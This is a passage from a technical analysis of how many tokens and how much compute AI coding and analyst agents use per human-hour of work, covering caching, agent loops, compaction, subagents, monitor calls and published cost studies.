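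Wang and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without notes, and the 2N rule may not hold for the resulting models. A looped transformer sends each token through the same layers several times, which adds arithmetic without adding parameters. GPT-6 Astra is such a model, according to a report that draganover cites. If Astra had as many active parameters as Sol but sent every token through all its layers three times, it would need 6N FLOP per token, and using a third of the tokens would save no compute. OpenAI hasn't published either model's size, but Astra's price per token is 2.5 times Sol's, and Artificial Analysis found that a coding task costs about 15% more with Astra. Compute may therefore have fallen less than the number of tokens, if it fell at all.

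### Using one model at one setting

N and T should come from the same model, at the same effort setting, on tasks that the model can do. On *OckBench*, GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 82% of problems with 3,177 tokens each, and V4-Flash at max effort solved 82.5% with 83,585. Combining V4-Flash's N with GPT-5.4's T would understate V4-Flash's compute by a factor of 26. Counting only computation with the weights, GPT-5.4 would use less compute than V4-Flash if it had fewer than about 340 billion active parameters.

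The effort setting has to be recorded because defaults differ. Moon found that GPT-5.6 uses medium effort by default, while Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 use high. Effort levels also aren't comparable between companies. On a language task in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1,076 reasoning tokens at max effort, while GPT-5.2 averaged 7,611 at xhigh.

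T should also be a mean, not a median, since a few very long responses account for much of the compute. In Moon's test on AIME 2026, the median problem cost about 10 cents with Fable 5, but the mean was 22 cents and the most expensive problem cost almost $2.

A model that can already do a task at low effort gains little from a higher setting. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five software repairs. K3 solved four of them at least 98% of the time overall, but a run at max effort cost 3.6 to 6.5 times as much as one at low effort, depending on the task. When the only description of one repair was the raw output of a failed test, K3 succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high or max. Max effort cost about 6.5 times as much as low on that task, so retrying at low effort until a run succeeds, which takes about two tries on average, would be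 cheaper than one run at max, provided that the attempts fail independently and a test catches the failures.

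## Counting tokens when an agent works in a loop

An agent works on a job in many short steps, and at each one the model receives the whole history of the job again. The provider's count of input tokens therefore grows much faster than the text.

Programmers call the software that runs the loop a scaffold. Suppose the job is to repair a program that fails a test. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, descriptions of the tools it may use and the user's request. The model writes an action, such as a command to run the test. The scaffold runs the command, adds the command and the resulting error message to the history, and sends everything back to the model, which writes its next action. One pass through the loop is a turn, and the loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of an action. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which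 43 developers used Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for their daily work. Each user request took 8.8 model calls on average.

### Fresh, cached and billed tokens

Suppose each turn adds *a* tokens to the history, counting both what the model writes and what the tools return. After *k* turns the history holds *ak* tokens, and these are the fresh tokens, which the model has to compute once. But the model receives *a* tokens on the first turn, 2*a* on the second and *ka* on the last, so the total input is

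a × (1 + 2 + … + k) = ak(k + 1)/2.

For 100 turns of 2,000 tokens:

- fresh tokens: 2,000 × 100 = 200,000;
- total input: 2,000 × 100 × 101 ÷ 2 = 10.1 million.

The provider bills all 10.1 million tokens, usually with a large discount for the 9.9 million read from the KV cache. Only the fresh tokens go through the weights, so multiplying 2N by the number of billed tokens overstates the computation done with the weights by a factor of (k + 1)/2, or about 50.

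This factor depends on the number of turns, not the amount of text. An agent that did the same work in 50 turns of 4,000 tokens would still process 200,000 fresh tokens, but its billed input would fall to 5.1 million. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) reports that agents that could act by writing Python finished in fewer steps than agents limited to shell commands, and that most of the efficiency gain came from making fewer calls.

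*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) compares several combinations of scaffold and model on the same work. Total input ranged from 294,000 to 3.75 million tokens, a factor of 12.8. The combination with the least input made five tool calls, and the one with the most made 79. The longest history in each run varied by a factor of only 1.8. If the cache worked and no run dropped part of its history, the number of fresh tokens also varied by a factor of only about 1.8.

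Real sessions start with instructions and tool descriptions already in the context. If these take up *s* tokens, the fresh tokens total *s* + *ak* and the input totals *ks* + *ak*(*k* + 1)/2. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) reports that coding agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, made a median of 42 calls (*k*) and added about 350 tokens per turn (*a*). It also gives a median starting context of 19,000 tokens (*s*) for Zhu and colleagues' data. Combining these figures gives 33,700 fresh tokens and 1.1 million input tokens, 33 times as many.

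### Adding attention back

Cached tokens still take some computation, because every new token attends to them. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the attention work of a call with C cached and U uncached tokens as roughly U × (C + U). Over a session, the average new token has half the final history before it. In the 100-turn example, 200,000 new tokens with an average of 100,000 tokens before each make 200,000 × 100,000 = 20 billion pairs of a new token and an earlier one.

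For Kimi K2.6, each pair takes about 2.5 million FLOP when the model reads the new token and 8.5 million when it writes it. Suppose the model writes 400 of each turn's 2,000 tokens and the tools return the other 1,600. Attention then takes

- for reading: 16 billion × 2.5 million = 4.0×10^16 FLOP;
- for writing: 4 billion × 8.5 million = 3.4×10^16 FLOP.

The last column of the table shows how many workers at human pace could run on 10^18 FLOP/s of useful compute if the session produced one human-equivalent hour of work.

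| Count for K2.6 | Calculation | FLOP | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 64 billion × 10.1 million billed tokens | 6.5×10^17 | 5,600 |
| Fresh tokens only | 64 billion × 200,000 fresh tokens | 1.3×10^16 | 280,000 |
| Fresh tokens plus attention | 1.3×10^16 + 7.4×10^16 | 8.7×10^16 | 41,000 |

The naive count is too high by a factor of about seven, and counting only fresh tokens gives a figure too low by about the same factor. In this session, attention takes almost six times as much compute as the weights. With the same mix of reading and writing, attention takes more compute than the weights once the history passes about 35,000 tokens.

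K2.6 also needs a smaller correction. The way to read 1,600 new tokens that uses the least compute is to expand the compressed vectors in the model's cache again, which takes about a billion FLOP per cached token. Doing this for 9.9 million cached tokens adds 1.0×10^16 FLOP, nearly as much as the computation with the weights.

A quick approximation is to count each cached token as a tenth of a fresh one, which is also roughly the ratio of the prices that Anthropic and OpenAI charge. The session then has the equivalent of 1.19 million fresh tokens and takes 7.6×10^16 FLOP, close to the result of the full calculation. The match is partly luck, because the right fraction depends on the model. Kimi K3 uses less compute for attention and has more active parameters, so a cached token takes only about 2% as much compute as a fresh one in the same session. Counting it as a tenth would make the total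 for K3 almost three times too high.

### Ratios in recorded sessions

Several groups have published token counts from agents in use. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes how SemiAnalysis recorded its own staff's work with coding agents and turned 393 Claude Code sessions into a test of AI hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* gives the median request as 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analyses 3.1 million agent calls by engineers at the software company JetBrains. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) follows a firm that used Claude Opus and then ran the open-weight model GLM on its own servers. The smallest sample comes from *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which reports the tokens an agent used over eight days while helping to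 build the study's software.

| Sessions | Input tokens per output token | Share of input from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| *Inference Economics*, GLM | 178 | 86.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 294 | 95.7% |
| SemiAnalysis, from the medians | 320 | |
| Agarwal and colleagues, median call | about 400 | |
| *The Scaffolding Matters* | 437 | 97.1% |
| *Inference Economics*, Opus | 758 | |

These ratios mostly reflect how often the scaffold resent the same text. Zhu and colleagues recorded about 12.5 uncached input tokens per output token. *LoLBench* (2026), a test of agents on long software projects, gives an average of 11. An estimate that counted only output tokens would therefore miss more than nine tenths of the tokens the chips process.

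The median call in Zhu and colleagues' data had about 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens. A call with all three median counts would take K2.6 about 5.5×10^14 FLOP, and the weights account for an eighth of that. The naive count gives 7.7×10^15 FLOP, 14 times too high.

Logs are also easy to misread because providers label tokens differently. Anthropic splits input into tokens read from the cache, tokens written to the cache and "uncached" tokens. In the eight days of work that *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* describes, the uncached count was 6,805. But the model also computed the 48.7 million tokens it wrote to the cache, so the uncached count alone understates the computed input by a factor of about 7,000. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* notes that Codex includes cached tokens in its input figure, while opencode, another coding agent, leaves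 out cache reads. The computed input is therefore the sum of uncached and cache-write tokens for Claude, and the input figure minus cached tokens for Codex.

### When the cache misses

The cache hit rate is the share of input tokens that the chips can load instead of computing. The 100-turn session has a hit rate of 98% even with a perfect cache, because each turn contains some new text. A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the input tokens that the chips must compute, from 2% to 4% of the total.

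In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, only 19% of the input that the chips computed was new, so the chips computed 5.3 times as much input as they would have with a perfect cache. Including output, the naive count is about 22 times the number of tokens that went through the weights. With a perfect cache, the ratio would have been 80 to 90.

Most of the waste came after pauses, because providers delete a cache that nobody has used for a while. *TokTier*, a paper on software for running agents, used the same data to measure how much of a call's input came from the cache after pauses of different lengths. *TokTier* (2026) gives these averages:

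| Time since the previous call | Average share from the cache |
|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 96% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 93% |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 70% |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 58% |
| Over an hour | 17% |

Most of the long pauses occur while a person reads the agent's work and decides what to ask next. The cache hit rate was 84.4% for calls that followed a user's message and 97.5% for calls that followed a tool's result. The higher rate is the better guide for an agent that works alone, if its tools return results quickly. An agent that waits two hours for an experiment to finish may lose its cache in the meantime.

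Some recomputation happens even without pauses. Zhu and colleagues found that with Claude and GPT-5.5, the text the model had just written was usually treated as new input on the next call. They hypothesize that the chips that write the output discard its keys and values to avoid sending them back to shared storage. Each written token then goes through the weights twice. This could account for at most about a tenth of the unnecessary computation in their data.

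A cache miss adds more compute the later it happens. If K2.6 lost its cache halfway through the 100-turn session, it would have to process 100,000 tokens again, which would take 1.9×10^16 FLOP and raise the session's total by 22%. A miss at the end would add 6.3×10^16 FLOP, or 72%. With no cache at all, the session would take about 2.3×10^18 FLOP, which is 27 times the figure with a working cache and more than the naive count, which leaves out attention.

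Cache misses are common in commercial use. Chang and colleagues examined 35,037 sessions from a day's use of a coding agent, on a service that kept caches for five minutes. Nearly 60% of the sessions lost their cache at least once. These losses accounted for 56% of the tokens the service wrote to its caches, and for an estimated 31.5% of the cost at Claude Opus 4.6 prices.

Keeping caches for longer reduces computation but takes up more memory. Zhu and colleagues calculated that chips would compute 7.4 times as much input as necessary if caches were deleted after five minutes, but only 1.8 times as much if they were deleted after an hour. The one-hour limit would require about 2.7 times as much storage for idle sessions.

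Faults in the software can matter more than the time limit. On one set-up that Quilici and colleagues tested, the hit rate was 28.8% when 96.0% was possible, because sessions sometimes resumed on a chip that didn't hold their cache. As a result, the chips computed about 18 times as much input as necessary. In AMD's own software for running models, correcting how part of the cache was stored raised the hit rate from 5.6% to 96.45%. An estimate for chips that run agents should use a measured hit rate, because the rate can vary widely even for the same model and session.

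### Summarising the history

Scaffolds keep the history within the model's context limit by having the model write a summary that replaces most of the earlier text. This is called compaction. Chang and colleagues counted 3,170 compactions in their 35,037 sessions. The model read an average of 176,000 tokens and wrote 5,000 per compaction, and 99% of the compactions shortened the history by more than 70%.

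A compaction of that size would take K2.6 about 8×10^15 FLOP if the history was still in the cache, and about 6×10^16 if it wasn't. Every later token then takes less compute, because there is less text to attend to. Suppose the 100-turn session replaces its first 100,000 tokens with a 5,000-token summary after 50 turns. The billed input falls from 10.1 million to about 5.5 million tokens. The compute, including writing the summary, falls by about a third, from 8.7×10^16 to 5.7×10^16 FLOP.

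The saving shrinks if the summary leaves out something the agent needs. Rereading 20,000 tokens of files right after compaction would cancel almost a third of the saving, mainly because those tokens stay in the history for the next 50 turns.

Compaction also makes the final length of the history a poor measure of the work. The example ends with a history of 105,000 tokens, but the agent has processed more than 200,000. Finding the true number requires a log of every call.

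### Subagents

Some scaffolds let an agent hand part of a job to subagents, which are separate runs of a model with their own histories. A subagent might search a large codebase and report back in a few paragraphs, so the files it reads don't enter the main agent's history. In SemiAnalysis's benchmark, 44% of the sessions used at least one subagent, for a total of 1,697 subagent runs.

Subagents usually raise the number of fresh tokens, because each one needs instructions and may read the same files as the others. They can still reduce compute. Suppose four subagents handle 60 turns of the 100-turn job, 15 each. Each starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and sends back a 1,000-token report.

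| | One agent | Main agent and four subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh tokens | 200,000 | 244,000 |
| Billed input | 10.1 million | about 3.2 million |
| FLOP with K2.6 | 8.7×10^16 | 4.1×10^16 |

The number of fresh tokens rises by 22%, but the compute falls by more than half because no history gets longer than 84,000 tokens. With Kimi K3, whose attention takes less compute, the reduction would be about a quarter. The example also assumes that the subagents need no more turns than the single agent did. Four subagents that each investigated the whole problem could easily use more compute than one agent.

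Omitting the subagents from the count is a bigger risk than misjudging their efficiency. Their calls are separate from the main agent's, so in this example a log of the main agent alone would include only about a third of the fresh tokens.

### Monitoring models

Many scaffolds also call a model to check whether an action is safe or whether the agent is stuck. In Chang and colleagues' data, these and similar calls added only 6.5 million input tokens over the whole day, or about 190 per session, compared with hundreds of millions for compaction.

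A monitor that reads everything the agent does would add far more. If the monitor is a different model, it can't use the agent's KV cache and has to process the history itself. A monitor with a tenth of K2.6's active parameters uses 1.3×10^15 FLOP for the weights if it keeps its own cache and reads the 200,000 tokens once. If it has no cache and rereads the full history before every action, it uses 6.5×10^16 FLOP for the weights, three quarters of what the agent uses.

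Published traces may omit the calls used to monitor an agent. Quilici and colleagues removed Claude Code's security-monitor calls from their data because they considered them specific to that product. Their figures therefore exclude the monitor, but a company that relied on agents to work unsupervised would probably have to run one.

### Shorter tool output, higher bill

Shortening what tools return may not save money, even if agents spend most of their tokens on reading. Agarwal and colleagues cite a result in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%. They write that the agent spent extra turns diagnosing problems and reading the missing text again.

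In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) ran Claude Code on 103 programming tasks with three Claude models, with and without tools that shorten text. The most aggressive of these tools, RTK-ML, cut an estimated 5.62 million tokens of tool output to 3.46 million. Its runs succeeded about as often as ordinary ones but cost 6.8% more, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 11.3%. Weinberger and Hozez are less sure of the cause of this increase.

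Tool output accounted for only about 3.3% of the cost, so removing 38.4% of it could save only about 1.3%. Nearly three quarters of the cost came from the scaffold's instructions and tool descriptions, which the model received again on every turn. The average number of turns rose from 4.46 to 4.69, or about 5%, which would outweigh the saving. Weinberger and Hozez offer the extra turns as a possible explanation but did not test it separately.

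The data also give little support for a general rule that shorter output costs more. On 87 of the 100 tasks analysed with the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, RTK-ML removed less than 0.1% of the tool output. Across those tasks, the amount of text removed was only weakly related to the change in cost, and the relationship could have been due to chance.

The sessions were also short. In a long session, the history can be much longer than the scaffold's instructions, so shortening tool output could save much more. In one session that Chang and colleagues describe, which ended after 261 steps, the history made up 84% of the input. But when Weinberger and Hozez tried an earlier version of their tool on three longer programming tasks, it again raised the cost, by 6.5%.

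Extra turns that add little text raise the bill by much more than they raise the compute. If a history holds 120,000 cached tokens and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for them, each extra turn costs as much as 12,000 fresh input tokens, plus the price of anything new. But if K2.6 writes only 100 tokens on that turn, it does about as much arithmetic as it takes to run 1,700 tokens through its weights. An estimate of T should therefore start from the separate counts of computed, cached and written tokens wherever a log provides them.

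## Estimating tokens from work that agents have done

Running an agent on tasks with known human times and counting its tokens gives T without any assumption about how people think. The procedure is:

1. Choose tasks that competent people have completed against the clock.
2. Fix the model, effort setting and scaffold, and run the agent on each task until its work passes a check or it reaches a limit.
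3. Record the fresh input, cached input and output of every call, including calls by subagents.
4. Add up the tokens from all attempts, successful or not.
5. Divide the total by the human hours in the tasks that passed.

The table gives an invented example.

| Task | Human time | Attempts | Passed | Fresh tokens, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a failing test | 15 minutes | 1 | Yes | 60,000 |
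| Add an export option | 1 hour | 2 | Yes | 240,000 |
| Find a memory leak | 2 hours | 1 | Yes | 180,000 |
| Redesign the login system | 4 hours | 3 | No | 900,000 |

The agent used 1.38 million fresh tokens and delivered 3.25 hours of accepted work, so T is about 425,000 tokens per hour. Leaving out the tokens spent on the failed login system would give 148,000, which is right only for a company that knew in advance not to give the agent that task. Counting all 7.25 hours of work as delivered would give 190,000. Averaging the three successful tasks' own ratios also gives 190,000, because it gives the 15-minute fix as much weight as the two-hour search. Counting only the weights, 10^18 FLOP/s running a model with 100 billion active parameters can support about 42,000 workers at human pace if T is 425,000, or about 122,000 if T is 148,000.

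The cached tokens need a separate total, because they add to the compute only through attention.

### GPT-5 on METR's tasks

METR's time-horizon tasks suit this procedure because METR has paid people to do many of them. Epoch AI concluded from METR's data that GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which is 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's estimated output would be enough for 2.4 million to 24 million digital workers, rather than the 80 million implied by the speed of human thought.

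Epoch AI's range doesn't separate fresh tokens from cached ones. When an agent works in a loop, billed tokens can outnumber fresh ones by 20 to one or more, so including or excluding cached tokens could change the estimate by more than the tenfold difference between the ends of the range.

In METR's data on individual runs, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks that take people one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Each run's cost is its total tokens multiplied by the average of the model's input and output prices. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives those prices as $1.25 and $10 per million tokens, an average of $5.63. At that price, $1.29 pays for about 230,000 tokens, or 115,000 to 230,000 per human-hour.

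The same method roughly reproduced the costs that METR had recorded exactly for a few runs. It couldn't have if most of the tokens were cached input, which cost only $0.125 per million with GPT-5. METR's totals therefore probably count most tokens once, and Epoch AI's range is closer to fresh tokens than to billed ones. But the $1.29 median covers only successful runs, and adding the tokens from failures would move T further into the range.

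METR has also published a chart for a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that plots time horizon against the number of tokens allowed per task. The model appears to need an allowance of tens of millions of tokens to reach a horizon of a few hours. Dividing the allowance by the horizon gives about 10 million tokens per human-hour, ten times the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. A run can finish long before it reaches its allowance, so this figure isn't T.

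### Sixteen thousand software repairs

Bai and colleagues measured token use directly by running eight models four times each on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a selection of repairs from SWE-bench. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B. All ran in the same scaffold, OpenHands, which sent back the whole history at every step without summarising it. They counted billed tokens. On average, a repair took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a coding puzzle that a model answers in one turn, and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code.

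**Variation between runs.** The paper's abstract mentions differences of up to 30-fold between runs on the same task, but that is the extreme case. On average over all 500 problems, the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

Smékal's experiment with Kimi K3 in August 2026 supports the lower figure as a description of ordinary runs. K3 worked on five problems from the same benchmark, with 15 runs for each combination of task description and effort level. Within a combination, the geometric standard deviation of the cost was typically 1.34, so about two thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the median. If costs are lognormally distributed with that spread, the most expensive of four runs costs on average about 1.9 times as much as the cheapest, which is almost exactly what Bai and colleagues found.

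The same distribution would very rarely produce a 30-fold difference. Bai and colleagues had 4,000 sets of four runs (eight models on 500 problems), and under this distribution the largest ratio among them would be only about five or six. The extreme cases must have some other cause, such as an agent that gave up early or got stuck.

Ordinary variation between runs matters little for T, because it averages out. A geometric standard deviation of 1.34 corresponds to an ordinary standard deviation of about 30% of the mean. For the average of 20 similar tasks, each run once, the error is about 7%. The variation matters much more to someone budgeting for a single job.

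Bai and colleagues ranked each problem's four runs by cost and found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. A tight token limit might not save money, though, because it would also cut off expensive runs that were going to succeed.

**Variation between models.** Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The models ranked much the same by token use on the 230 problems that all eight models solved as on the 100 that all eight failed, so the difference did not arise because some models got further with hard problems. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 opened and edited fewer files, while about half of the file actions by models such as Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder repeated an earlier action on the same file.

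Kimi K2 had the highest token use and the lowest accuracy of the eight models. Estimating K2's T from GPT-5's token count would therefore give a figure that is far too low, even though both models did the same work in the same scaffold.

Most models also used more tokens on problems that no model solved than on problems that every model solved. The difference was less than 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for K2. Suppose K2 used 2 million tokens on each of the 230 problems it solved and 4 million on each of the 100 it failed. The successes would then account for 460 million tokens and the failures for 400 million, so counting only the successes would understate T by almost half. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognise when they can't solve a problem and should stop.

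### Human time is a weak guide to one task's tokens

SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long each repair would take a professional developer, in bands from under 15 minutes to over four hours. Bai and colleagues compared these ratings with the tokens that agents used. The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both measures put the problems in the same order. Harder repairs did tend to take more tokens, but with many exceptions:

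- 6.7% of the repairs rated under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average repair rated over an hour;
- 11.1% of the repairs rated over an hour took fewer tokens than the average repair rated under 15 minutes.

Part of the mismatch may come from the ratings, which are estimates in broad bands rather than measured times. People and agents also find different things difficult. An agent may immediately spot a fault that would take a developer an afternoon to find. It may also need to read dozens of files to make a change that the developer could make from memory.

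This makes T vary widely from task to task. If a ten-minute repair and a two-hour repair each take 1 million tokens, T is 6 million for the first and 500,000 for the second. Dividing their combined tokens by their combined hours gives about 920,000, which is the right figure for an employer who needs both repairs. A firm that gave its agents only ten-minute repairs would need to use 6 million, so the sample has to contain short and long tasks in the same proportions as the work being estimated.

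Agents don't reliably predict how many tokens they will need for a task. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the software and predict how many tokens the repair would take, without attempting it. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, and every model tended to predict too few tokens, especially input tokens. For Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, making the prediction cost more than twice as much as doing the repair.

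A trial run works better. Smékal used results from four of his tasks to predict the cost of the fifth, and was typically off by 161%. Adding a single run of the fifth task, which cost $0.11, cut the typical error to 36%, and ten runs cut it to 25%. One cheap run at low effort was enough to predict the cost at max effort, because the method also uses what was learned from the other tasks about effort levels and descriptions. All five tasks were repairs to Python software, so the method may do worse on a new task of a different kind.

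### What the agent is told

Benchmarks usually describe tasks more carefully than a busy colleague would. Smékal measured how this affects cost by giving K3 progressively shorter descriptions of the same repairs. Reducing a full specification to a plain account of what the user wanted raised the cost by 29.7% on average, with increases ranging from 13% to 115% depending on the task. Removing a single section, such as the list of assumptions, usually changed the cost by only a few per cent.

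When the description stated the solution and K3 only had to apply it, K3 used between 5% and 19% of the tokens it used with a full specification. So most of the tokens in these repairs went to working out and testing what to change rather than writing the change. The engineer who maintains the software may already know the solution and be able to state it in a sentence. Tokens per human-hour can then be very low, but only if the human hours exclude the work the engineer has already done.

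The opposite case is probably more common in offices, where part of the job is finding out what the client wants. An agent that can't ask has to guess, and each wrong guess adds tokens. Smékal's descriptions were short but identified the right problem, so his 29.7% doesn't include tokens spent solving the wrong problem.

### Tokens in paid office work

Figures from businesses are less precise, but they cover a wider range of work than software repairs. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, May 2026) includes a table of example tasks that SemiAnalysis's staff gave to Claude Opus 4.7, and compares the cost in tokens with the cost of human labour. The tasks included turning spreadsheets into dashboards, building financial models and analysing company earnings. One reader estimated from the table that eight hours of an analyst's work cost roughly $7 to $30 in tokens. At the article's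 average price of $0.99 per million tokens, this is about 7 to 30 million billed tokens per workday.

One energy forecaster revised a model of the electricity that AI labour would need in response to these figures. The forecaster lowered the assumed number of tokens per workday from 140 million to about 10 million, and the assumed price per million tokens from $5 to $1. Because the model derives electricity from spending, these changes together cut the electricity per workday 70-fold if everything else stayed the same. The forecaster kept a wide range around the new number, partly because analysts' work may be easier to automate than most.

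The average price also reveals how many of the tokens were fresh. Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million tokens for fresh input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output, and SemiAnalysis's staff used about 300 input tokens for every output token. With a cache hit rate *h*, a million tokens cost approximately

0.997 × [0.50h + 5(1 − h)] + 0.003 × 25 dollars.

This comes to $0.99 when *h* is about 91%, which is consistent with the hit rate of over 90% that Nishball and colleagues report. So about 9% of the billed tokens were fresh input or output. The 7 to 30 million tokens billed per workday then include 0.7 to 2.8 million fresh ones, or about 80,000 to 350,000 per human-hour.

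SemiAnalysis's total consumption suggests that the examples are unusually efficient. The company used just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month, or about 240 million per working day. At 7 to 30 million tokens per workday of labour, each employee's agents would have been doing the work of 8 to 34 people. That is possible, because agents are cheap enough to use on work that nobody would have paid a person to do. But the total also includes failed attempts, abandoned ideas and agents left running, which a few chosen examples would leave out. If the agents added the work of two people per employee, the company was using 120 million tokens per workday of labour, close to the figure that the energy forecaster had abandoned.

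Nishball and colleagues also write that some of the work would not have been possible before. A task that no person has done has no measured human time, so someone has to guess the denominator of T. The examples come from an article arguing that customers get far more value from tokens than they pay for, which is a reason to treat them as favourable cases.

### The counts on one scale

The table converts these measurements to tokens per human-hour so that they can be compared. The conversions for the two software studies assume that a repair takes a developer half an hour, which is a guess based on the experts' time bands.

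The token estimates for K3 are converted from Smékal's average costs of $0.12 per run at low effort and $0.56 at max. Over the whole experiment, output made up 2.7% of the tokens and 51.1% of the cost. At $15 per million output tokens, the average price across all tokens was therefore about $0.79 per million, so a run used roughly 150,000 billed tokens at low effort and 710,000 at max. Because 96.3% of the input was cached, only about 6% of the tokens were fresh, meaning output or uncached input. The table applies the same share to Bai and colleagues' counts.

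| Work and model | Billed tokens per human-hour | Fresh tokens per human-hour |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, GPT-5 (Epoch AI) | | 100,000 to 1 million |
| METR's tasks, GPT-5, successes only | | 115,000 to 230,000 |
| Repairs, Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 (Bai and colleagues) | at least 3 million | at least 190,000 |
| Repairs, Kimi K3 from low to max effort (Smékal) | 290,000 to 1.4 million | 19,000 to 90,000 |
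| Analysts' work, Opus 4.7 (Nishball and colleagues) | 0.9 to 3.8 million | 80,000 to 350,000 |

Most of the counts lie between about 20,000 and 350,000 fresh tokens. The low figures for K3 come from five problems, four of which it almost always solved, so they include hardly any failures. The analysts' figures probably leave out failures too. A T of 100,000 to 1 million fresh tokens is therefore reasonable for software and analysts' work that current agents can do. Recent models doing routine jobs are more likely to fall in the lower half of that range. For the model with 100 billion active parameters, the full range comes to 2×10^16 to 2×10^17 FLOP per human-hour for the weights alone. At that rate, 10^18 FLOP/s would support between 18,000 and 180,000 workers at human pace.

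Multiplying 2N by SemiAnalysis's billed tokens instead of its fresh tokens would overstate the computation with the weights about elevenfold. An estimate that starts from dollars may also use the wrong prices. Bai and colleagues quote a cached-input price for GPT-5 that is a tenth of the normal input price, but the formula in their appendix uses a fifth. Their token counts don't depend on the formula.

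### Do longer tasks take more tokens per hour?

All these counts come from tasks that would take a person minutes or hours. Using them for jobs that last weeks assumes that T stays the same as tasks get longer.

This assumption is clearly wrong for billed tokens. Suppose the 100-turn session in the earlier example produces an hour of work. The first half uses 5.1 million input tokens per human-hour and the whole session uses 10.1 million, while fresh tokens stay at 200,000 per human-hour. With Kimi K2.6, the compute rises from about 5×10^16 FLOP per human-hour for the first half to 8.7×10^16 for the whole session.

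Agents may also need more fresh tokens for each hour of a longer task, but the best-known evidence is about cost in dollars. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that agents' hourly costs have been rising as their time horizons have grown. If so, the trend in time horizons is a misleading guide to what will be affordable, because part of the progress comes from spending more on each hour of work.

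Ord defined the hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at the model's 50% time horizon, divided by that horizon in human hours. He took his numbers from a METR chart that plots the horizon each model reaches against the spending limit per task. On the chart, people's horizon grows in proportion to spending, at about $120 an hour. The models' curves rise steeply at first, then flatten.

| Model | At a cheaper point on the curve | Near its longest horizon |
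|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour | $13 an hour |
| GPT-5 | $13 an hour (45-minute tasks) | $120 an hour (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 an hour | $350 an hour (90-minute tasks) |

For GPT-5, these readings imply a budget of about $10 for a 45-minute horizon and about $240 for a two-hour horizon. The budget grows almost 25-fold while the horizon grows less than threefold, and the additional 75 minutes of horizon cost about $184 per hour.

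How much the hourly cost rises depends on the shape of the curve. METR (2026) describes two common patterns for returns to spending. Multiplying the budget by a given factor either adds a fixed amount to the result or multiplies the result by a fixed factor. If GPT-5's curve continued, another 25-fold increase in the budget would raise its horizon from two hours to three and a quarter under the first pattern, or to a little over five under the second. The hourly cost rises steeply in both cases. METR adds that there may be no consistent relationship.

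Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. This held at each model's cheapest point and near its plateau, which he defined as the point where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He called the evidence moderate and listed several weaknesses. The chart covers only a few models, and some curves jump at the end because the model did not submit its answer until the last moment. METR had also estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of an older model, o1, so their true costs might be several times lower.

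### The reply to Ord

A reply on an online forum used METR's data on individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, it took the successful runs on tasks whose human times were close to the model's 50% horizon, then divided the cost of each run by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. Recent leading models cost about 3% as much as people, and the ratio had not risen as horizons grew. Among a single model's successful runs, the ratio was no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones.

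The reply also estimated the length of the longest tasks that models could complete at least half the time if companies refused to pay more than a set fraction of the human cost. That length doubled about every three months with a limit of 1/4 of the human cost, with a limit of 1/32, and with no limit.

The two analyses differ mainly because they divide different amounts of money. Ord divides the maximum that a model may spend on any task by its time horizon. The reply divides what a run actually cost by the length of the task it completed. METR fits the horizon to results on tasks of all lengths, so a success on a four-hour task can lengthen a horizon of less than two hours. The spending limit has to be high enough to cover that four-hour task, even if most tasks cost far less.

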